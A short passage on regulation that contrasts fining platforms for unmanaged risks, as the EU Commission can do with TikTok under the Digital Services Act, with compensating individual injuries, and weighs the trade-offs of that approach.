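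Regulators can avoid the problem by regulating the risk instead of compensating the injury. To fine TikTok under the DSA, the Commission must show that the company failed to assess or reduce a risk, but it doesn't have to identify anyone a video made ill. This approach suits harms that affect a small share of users but many people in total. However, it also makes it easier to punish a company for a risk that turns out to be small, and the 30,000 receive no compensation.
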